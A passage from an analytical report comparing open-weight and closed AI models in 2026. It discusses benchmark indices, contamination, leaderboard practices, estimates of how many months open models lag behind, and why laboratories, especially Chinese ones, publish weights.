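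GPQA Diamond separated models well in 2024, but all six models in the full table now score between 91.7% and 96.1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its index in September because models had saturated it, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

### Composite indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The table shows their weights in version 5.0.1 and which tests have secret questions or answers.

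| Test | Subject | Weight | Secret | Changed in version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | business projects | 15% | yes | no |
| AutomationBench-AA | office software | 5% | yes | no |
| GDP.pdf | long documents | 5% | no | weight halved |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source programs | 15% | yes | new |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 10% | no | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | research tasks | 15% | no | new |
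| CritPt v2 | research-level physics | 10% | yes | harder questions |
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge | 15% | yes | new and revised questions |
| HLE-Diamond | academic questions | 10% | no | replaces the original exam |

AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. K3.1 Pro's rating of 1,678 becomes 59%, which contributes 8.8 of the model's 46 points.

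An average like this is easy to understand, but it changes whenever the tests do. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the ECI, deals with this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The method, set out in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes as a way to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

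expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score rises almost linearly with capability in the middle of the range and flattens out near 0% and 100%. The slope sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a harder one has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A is run only on the easier benchmark and scores 73%. Since σ(1) is 0.73, α(C − D) must be 1, so A's capability is 150 + 1/0.1 = 160. Model B is run only on the harder benchmark and scores 38%. Since σ(−0.5) is 0.38, B's capability is 165 − 0.5/0.1 = 160, the same as A's, although A's score is almost twice as high.

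In reality nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI's software estimates every C, D and α together, finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

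One number cannot describe a model with uneven abilities. With a slope of 0.1, K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would put it 0.3 points behind Opus 5.5, and its score on HLE-Diamond would put it almost nine points behind. The ECI would put the gap somewhere in between, depending on which benchmarks it included. Epoch AI found a second pattern in the scores, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Claude models did well at agent tasks and less well at mathematics and images. The ECI also cannot detect when a developer has inflated a score by training on the questions.

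In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced an index of the same type, the Progress Index, which covers models released since November 2022. The company still uses its Intelligence Index to measure the current leaders.

### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis changes its tests so often that a score means little without the version number.

| Model | 4.0 (April 2026) | 4.1 (June to August) | 4.3 (September) | 5 (from October) |
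|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | — | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | 36 | — |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | — | 60 | 45 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | — | — | 46 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 60 | 55 | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | — | 60 | 50 | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | — | — | 58 | 58 |

K2.6 scored 11 points lower in Artificial Analysis's June comparison (2026) than in its April one, although the model had not changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's April preview scored 52, while the finished August version scored 36 despite being better. GLM-5.3's 60 comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The September scores for GLM-5.3 and MiMo come from Xiaomi's announcement of MiMo, and they fit Artificial Analysis's own page on version 4.3, where GLM-5.3 and K3 lead the open models and the third-placed model has 42 points.

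Version 5 came out on 28 October. Tests with secret questions or answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 45%. Opus 5.5 kept its 58 points, while GLM-5.3 lost 13 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro lost 16. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from three points to 12, but it counts K3.1 Pro as open, although its weights were not out yet. The gap between the leader and the best model that anyone could download grew from 12 points to 26. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest line, scored 36, higher than any downloadable model.

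The details of version 5 do not support optimisation for public questions as the main explanation for the lower scores. IT之家 concludes that the new version removed points that developers had gained this way. Such optimisation is contamination in a broad sense, and a larger share of secret questions would expose it.

Open models did worst on two new tests whose questions are public. In Moonshot's table, GLM-5.3 scores 8.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 25.1% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 63.3% and 60.9% for Opus 5.5. These two tests have weights of 15% and 10%, and account for about 12 of the 26 points between the models. Open models did better on FrontierCode 2.0, the only entirely new secret test, which grades changes to real open-source programs by whether the programs' maintainers would accept them. Opus 5.5 came first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini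 4 Argon, which scored 25.7% at its high setting.

Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Open models had done well on it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a rating of 1746, compared with 1573 for GPT-6 Astra. Dropping the test would have widened the gap even if no developer had trained on test questions.

The best evidence for contamination comes from comparing scores on Humanity's Last Exam with scores on HLE-Diamond, its cleaned-up version. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls from 42.6% to 21.6%, while GPT-6 Astra rises from 53.6% to 65.8%. The original exam contained wrong answers, so a model that had memorised them would lose points once they were corrected, and a model that had worked out the right answers would gain. However, HLE-Diamond also has a different mix of questions, half of them chosen for reasoning, and that alone could favour the stronger closed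 models.

A clean test for contamination needs new questions that are just like the old ones. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models, including several from Mistral, scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading closed models scored about the same. Nobody has published a comparison like this for version 5. Version 5's results mostly show that open models are much weaker at scientific work and hard academic questions than the older versions suggested. Contamination probably added to the drop in scores, by an unknown amount.

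PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 65 points on the index, in November. That puts K3.1 Pro 19 points behind. Below K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis listed six open models with scores between 30 and 35 in late November. Their order is not very reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 32 to 33 within weeks, probably because Artificial Analysis regraded the physics test.

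### Public and private benchmarks

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without training on its questions, by using reinforcement learning on many closely similar tasks. The model improves at that kind of task, but its score then overstates its ability at everything else. The researchers still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though their composite of four agent benchmarks may put Kimi K3 above it. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

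If training of this kind is common, open models should do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and they do. In 2026, the time open models need to match closed models' scores is almost twice as long on eight private benchmarks as on nine public ones. Both groups of benchmarks show much the same trend over the years, so public scores are still informative, but they understate the gap between open and closed models.

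WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks, tests how well models write programs for 19 unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics competition in January 2025, but it scored below o1's earlier preview version on WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had not matched the preview version on WeirdML by that summer either.

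The comparison of 17 benchmarks may overstate the gap between open and closed models on private tests, because some of those tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to many questions from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and developers of closed models receive the ARC-AGI puzzles whenever someone tests their models through an API.

Hosting could have the same effect. A tester who wants to keep questions secret will avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the model from another company that promises not to store data. To measure how such hosts affect a model, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights on its own machines and compared their scores with those of hosted copies on the same tests. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, some hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less, because they cut off answers before the model had finished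 reasoning. On a test of tool use, some hosted copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

Willison writes that even knowing how far a host has compressed the weights is not enough to predict how well the model will perform. Bad hosting can therefore ruin a single result without the tester noticing. Bad hosting is less likely to explain a gap twice as large across eight private benchmarks, because several of the testers choose their hosts carefully and most copies of some models work as they should. Probably, hosting exaggerates the private gap somewhat and training towards public tests hides part of the real gap.

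### User votes

Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, turns people's votes between two anonymous answers into a ranking. It fits a rating R to each model so that the ratings best explain all the votes:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means 53%. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

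Visitors ask their own questions, so there is no fixed list of answers for a model to memorise. But voters also reward answers for being long, friendly or neatly formatted, and they often cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

Meta took advantage of this in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place Arena rating of 1417. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. This version gave long answers full of emoji. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers, said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and changed its rules. The version that people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on benchmark questions.

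The dispute widened to Arena itself when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Arena let large developers do this and publish only the result they liked best. Publishing only the highest score inflates the rating even if all the variants are equally good. If ratings have a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equal models will be rated roughly 20 points too high on average. The paper also found that closed models appeared in far more comparisons than open ones, which gave their developers more data on what voters like. Arena disputed some of the figures and defended private testing as a way to find the models people prefer.

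Votes can also be useful for judging a narrower skill. Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that visitors see. Voters can look at the finished page and try it, so they can judge it better than an answer about chemistry. They still see only how the page looks and behaves, so they would not notice a security hole in the code. The result shows that an open model can lead at something many people pay for, but not that K3 is the best model for programming in general.

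K3.1 Pro ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which is based on working sessions and combines several measures. Its results vary across those measures. In reliability at running commands, it is 7.9% better than average, the best result of any open model, whereas K3 was 4.5% worse than average. On the measure that compares users' praise with their complaints, K3.1 Pro scores 7.7%, up from K3's 1.3%. But on confirmed success, where the user explicitly says the job is done, K3.1 Pro is only 3.9% above average and fourth among open models.

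Of these measures, confirmed success is probably the closest to what users want, so K3.1 Pro's lead over other open models on Agent Arena is less secure than its first place suggests. Its 13th place overall is harder to dismiss, because users brought their own tasks, which no developer could have trained on in advance.

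## How many months open weights trail closed models

Researchers also estimate the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. K3.1 Pro's deficit on the Artificial Analysis index does not measure this. Researchers' estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months, and one press report expects up to nine. The figures differ partly because the lag is counted in different ways and partly because the tests differ.

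### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a closed model with the same or a higher score was publicly available and the day the open model's weights became public. He uses scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

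K3.1 Pro has 337 points on that index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Raschka gave the lag as 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and another 29 days had passed.

Open developers took 64 days to reach Fable 5.1's level, and that level was 93 days old on 3 December. The two figures are easy to confuse, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had caught up within 93 days.

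Measuring the lag continuously, instead of only when an open model is released, also gives a longer average for the same models. Suppose each leading open model is L days behind at release and stays in the lead among open models for T days. The lag grows from L to L + T before the next model brings it back to L, so it averages L + T/2. K3.1 Pro's weights were released 100 days after K3's. If T is 100 days and L is 64 days, the average is 114 days, almost twice the lag at release.

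Developers often announce a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as Franzen reported, which makes the lag 52 days if counted to the announcement. K3's lag was 84 days counted to its announcement and 95 days counted to the release of its weights. The announcement date is fairer for judging Moonshot's skill, because the model already existed by then. The date the weights were released matters for control, because nobody could download the model earlier.

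### Which closed model counts as the match

Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models range from zero to 16 months. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the lag is 16 months if GPT-4 is taken as its match. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days, counting from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. In October 2025 Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so by that rating Llama had no lag at release.

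Sixteen months overstates how far open models trailed GPT-4, because Llama was better than GPT-4, scoring 128 to GPT-4's 126 on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. Epoch AI also counts an earlier open model, DeepSeek-V2, as having caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, after about 14 months.

Raschka's 71 days could be too short. His series begins in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out. If it contains no older closed models, 71 days is the longest lag it could have shown for Llama. Epoch AI's ECI scores are consistent with GPT-4o being the first closed model to match Llama. Llama has 128.05 points, just below GPT-4o's 128.42 and above the 126.79 of Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. However, Epoch AI's table has no scores for the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo. If the November version had already reached Llama's level, the lag would be over eight months. So 71 days is probably about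 right, but Raschka's series alone cannot confirm it.

The estimate of no lag depends on how Epoch AI treats near-ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130.00 points, two more than Llama, and Epoch AI treats a difference that small as within the margin of error. This is reasonable for a single pair of models, but over many comparisons it shortens the estimated lag, because an open model can get credit for matching a closed model that is slightly better.

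### Averages from Epoch AI and Mozilla

In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average of three months, or 3.5 with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. For the later estimate, it drew one line for the best closed ECI score over time and another for the best open score, then measured how many months apart the lines were at each level of capability. Much of the drop from a year to three months must come from the change in method, because the second estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes most of the period the first one described. The drop therefore does not show that open models caught up between the two estimates.

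Epoch AI published a new estimate of four months in May 2026, with a method that lets the clock run:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it finds the open model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It finds the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It counts the days since then, and averages the result over the whole period.

Epoch AI tests whether a closed model is "significantly better" by recalculating every model's ECI many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark scores in which some scores appear several times and others not at all. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a lenient rule. If the open model must have the higher ECI, the average lag rises from four months to six.

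Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6 points, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. K2.6 had not yet caught up under the strict rule, but it probably had under the lenient one, because the plausible range for its score runs from about 148 to 159.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. It compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Judged by those release dates, the lag would be more than eight months, twice Epoch AI's headline figure. The difference comes partly from the lenient rule and partly from Epoch AI starting its count when closed models moved clearly ahead of the matched level. GPT-5 stayed at or near the top for months after its release.

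Mozilla took a different route in September 2026 and arrived at 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of the best closed models is 1.74 times as long as that of the best open ones, and that closed models double their horizon every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to lengthen their horizon by that factor:

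lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

The result depends as much on the doubling time as on the gap. With a doubling time of 3.9 months, Mozilla's figure for open models, the same gap would equal only 3.1 months. If both doubling times held, open models would catch up within about eleven months, but two fitted lines are weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. The lag estimate is useful mainly because it uses data other than the ECI and is still close to Epoch AI's four months.

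### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models and publishes its evaluations, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. Its first evaluation, in 2025, found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the best American models.

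CAISI (2026) evaluated the DeepSeek V4 Pro preview and estimated the lag at about eight months. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results with a method related to the ECI's. On the resulting scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

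CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The fields in which V4 Pro fell short explain much of this disagreement. In mathematics it matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests, and on GPQA Diamond it scored 90% to Opus's 91%. It was well behind on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

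| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran the published weights on rented machines, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set up the model correctly. But CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it secret, and its mandate includes assessing competition with other countries, so a reader might suspect it of choosing tests that favour American models. The ARC-AGI-2 result makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap, because an independent foundation runs that test and V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about as much there as on PortBench.

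In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for programming, which would put it at most two months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

The lag did not necessarily shrink from eight months to six between the two evaluations. The July results contain no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points, and they include a new security test. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, within the margin of error. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 later that month, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber security and gives no general lag.

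The same two models look much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied version 4.1 of that index to models of all ages and looked for the earliest closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open model | Estimate based on | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
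| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

These estimates all compare the release of an open model with that of a closed one, so differences this large must come mostly from the tests, not the counting rules. This fits the results on private benchmarks, where open models took almost twice as long to catch up as on public ones. For a buyer whose work resembles the public benchmarks, an open model may be two or three months behind, while someone with unusual tasks should expect a lag closer to CAISI's figures.

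### Is the gap closing?

After Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, Interconnects wrote that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then relied on estimates of six to 12 months. Interconnects also wrote that Chinese developers could stay close because catching up costs less than finding the next advance, and because companies with fewer customers can use more of their chips for training.

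The three-to-five-month figure was a judgement based on Moonshot's launch material and early rankings, because outsiders could not yet run the weights. It has held up reasonably well: Raschka's method put K3 at 95 days behind when the weights came out, and K3.1 Pro later cut the gap to 64 days. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, reports that the British institute's estimate for cyber security also fell, from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months.

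Over a longer period the trend is much less clear. yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months, but that peak depends on the index. Version 4.1 of the index consists of tests that are still hard for 2026 models, so early models all score low, and DeepSeek-V3 scores about the same as Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the first closed models to score higher than DeepSeek-V3 came out in September 2024. Its lag on the ECI was therefore three and a half months, which removes most of the apparent improvement since then. Raschka's figures show no steady decline either, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

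The argument that the gap is widening relies mainly on events since September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and gives two causes. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centres in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American developers have also made their models harder to distil.

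Both causes are plausible, but nobody measured the nine months. Tom's Hardware gives that figure as the lag that would result if the obstacles to distillation slowed Chinese developers further, and does not explain how it was calculated. The closest measurement it cites is an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 is weaker than K3.1 Pro, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far the best open model trails. On Raschka's running clock, K3.1 Pro would not be nine months behind until the start of June 2027, assuming nobody had published a better open model by then.

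The scores behind Raschka's short lags are better evidence that closed models are pulling away. On the Progress Index, Amazon's Ergo has 323 points, about the level of Claude Fable 5 from June, and K3.1 Pro has 337, about the level of Fable 5.1. Closed models therefore gained roughly 14 points in the 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. By 3 December, 93 days later, Claude Fable 5.2 had 368, a gain of about 31 points. K3.1 Pro came out only two months after the closed model it matched, but the leader has since moved further ahead, so the next open model will have a larger gap to close.

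The two sides are partly talking about different things. The lag at release shrank between DeepSeek-R1 and K3.1 Pro. The distance to the best closed model varies from month to month, and Mozilla put it at only five ECI points on 1 September, before the autumn releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's increase from three months to four does not settle the matter, because the later estimate is well within the earlier one's margin of error and uses a different method. If the limits on chips and distillation have a lasting effect, the lag at release should be longer for the open models of early 2027.

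### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

These estimates generally date a closed model from its release, but its developer has it earlier. After training, the developer tests the model, adds safeguards and prepares enough chips to serve customers, and it can use the model internally during this time. An open model's lag behind the developer is therefore its lag behind the released model plus the time the developer had the model before release. Raschka's method gives a lag of 64 days for K3.1 Pro, but if Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 for two months before September, K3.1 Pro was about four months behind Anthropic when its weights came out.

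This period can last months. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI first presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Counting from the presentation instead of the release would put an open model that matched o3 almost four months further behind. Even that may understate the lag, since OpenAI must have had a working version before it presented one.

Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because it compares only publicly available models and companies hold back their strongest ones for safety, business or competitive reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public, scored 80% on PortBench in CAISI's tests. Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June, scored 61%. GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 38 points behind Mythos Preview. CAISI also switched off the service-level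 safeguards on the American models when it measured their capabilities, so its scores are closer to what the laboratories' own staff can do with them.

Open developers also have their models before release, so the lag between the dates when laboratories finished training could be shorter or longer than the published lags. But the time an ability takes to spread from the first laboratory to the public runs from the day that laboratory had it to the day anyone could download a model with it. That period is always at least as long as the lag behind released models. Nobody outside the companies can measure it, because they seldom disclose when a model first worked.

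## Why developers release weights and why the lead moved to China

A company that publishes a model's weights lets its competitors sell the same model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google avoid this by keeping their best models closed. The most capable open-weight model therefore comes from the strongest laboratory willing to publish its best model, and since late 2024 that laboratory has been Chinese.

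### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing weights lets a developer reach more users than its own computers can serve. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3, but once the weights were out, other companies ran the model in their own data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Scientific American that publishing unlocks computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". The shortage of capacity at Moonshot shows how useful outside hosts are to a company with too few chips, though it didn't cause the release, because Moonshot had promised the weights before the rush of users began. Chan thinks US chip controls make open weights more attractive to Chinese laboratories but don't fully explain the choice.

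Moonshot still earns money from the model by selling subscriptions and API access. K3's licence also requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives the company a chance to charge them.

Publishing weights also attracts users who would not use the developer's own service. A German bank that would never send its documents to a service in Beijing can run K3 on its own machines. Interconnects argues that Chinese laboratories first released weights for practical reasons, to gain adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. It says their real aim was the same as OpenAI's, to build the best model they could.

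Open models can also push down rivals' prices. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist", and Interconnects agrees with his economic argument that closed laboratories earning less per customer have less to spend on the next model. K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens, while Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives $50 for Claude Fable. But Anthropic could still charge $50 in September, two months after K3 appeared, and Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue above $65 billion. Open models may also become more expensive. Mozilla records that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 on 16 August, the first rise in list price for an open model.

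The evidence that releasing weights helps recruiting is mostly what executives say. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in early 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems and that this helped Meta hire. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that year that publishing gives a company cultural appeal and that a lead protected by secrecy is temporary. Both claims are plausible, but neither man was likely to argue against his own company's policy.

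Companies that sell other products or services lose less by giving a model away. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, and a business that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's machines to run it. Nvidia earns money on its chips no matter whose model runs on them, which helps explain why it publishes most of Nemotron's training data as well as its weights.

### Meta and OpenAI change course

*Meta releases open source AI model* (NZ Herald, July 2024) explains that Meta opened Llama because it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI and hoped other companies would build on Llama, as phone makers build on Google's Android. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's rules and fees for apps, and did not want Meta to depend on another company's platform again. By July 2024, people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times.

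A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was less committed, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Llama 4 had disappointed. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta then spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and reorganised its laboratories.

Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, and developers who had built on Llama were worried. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported on the day of the release that Meta planned an open version.

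On 10 August Meta released the small Muse Glimmer models with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, as he had in 2024. His newer argument was about China. He wanted American open models to be the world's best, and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers instead of restricting foreign models. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Being behind can't be the whole explanation, though, because Meta was also behind when it kept Muse Spark closed.

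Meta released the open version on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model. Moonshot's licence has the same threshold. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI was not Meta's business, so publishing cost it nothing. Meta's new terms suggest that it now wants to keep some of the income from selling access.

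OpenAI's return to open weights began under pressure from DeepSeek. Days after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it said that open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford closed ones. Two weeks later, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had also released the models because he expected the world to build mostly on Chinese open models if there was no American alternative.

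OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss, because it launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later as a closed service. Meta's August promise went further because it covered the company's best model on the market.

### Why the strongest open models are Chinese

In July 2026 Interconnects ranked the laboratories by their best models, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Moonshot third. If either American company had released the weights of its best model, the United States would have taken the open-weight lead. China's lead therefore depends on American companies' business choices as well as on Chinese skill. Those choices don't explain why Moonshot ranked above Google and Meta, which have far more money.

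China has kept the lead partly because many of its laboratories publish large models. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Tencent all did so in 2026, and when one had a weak release, another usually had a strong one. The American position in early 2025 depended largely on Meta, so when Llama 4 disappointed, there was no comparable open American model to replace it. Competition probably also keeps Chinese developers publishing, since a company can hardly charge for a closed model when a rival gives away a better one. Alibaba's promise to open Qwen3.8, made within days of K3's launch, fits this explanation.

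State encouragement came too late to explain how the lead began. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 months before the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supported open-source communities. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and Interconnects knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI from a senior leader. Xi's support makes it less likely that the government will stop companies from releasing their best models. Interconnects also takes it as a sign that Beijing does not consider the current models very dangerous.

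Chinese developers clearly get a lot from limited resources, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to better engineering. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it was misleading to describe Chinese laboratories as substantially more efficient, and that they were probably slightly more so out of necessity. By July, after K3, the same newsletter said it was "becoming clear" that they were far more capital efficient, having raised orders of magnitude less money than American ones. When Lambert joked to Moonshot's researchers that an OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100 chips, they were shocked.

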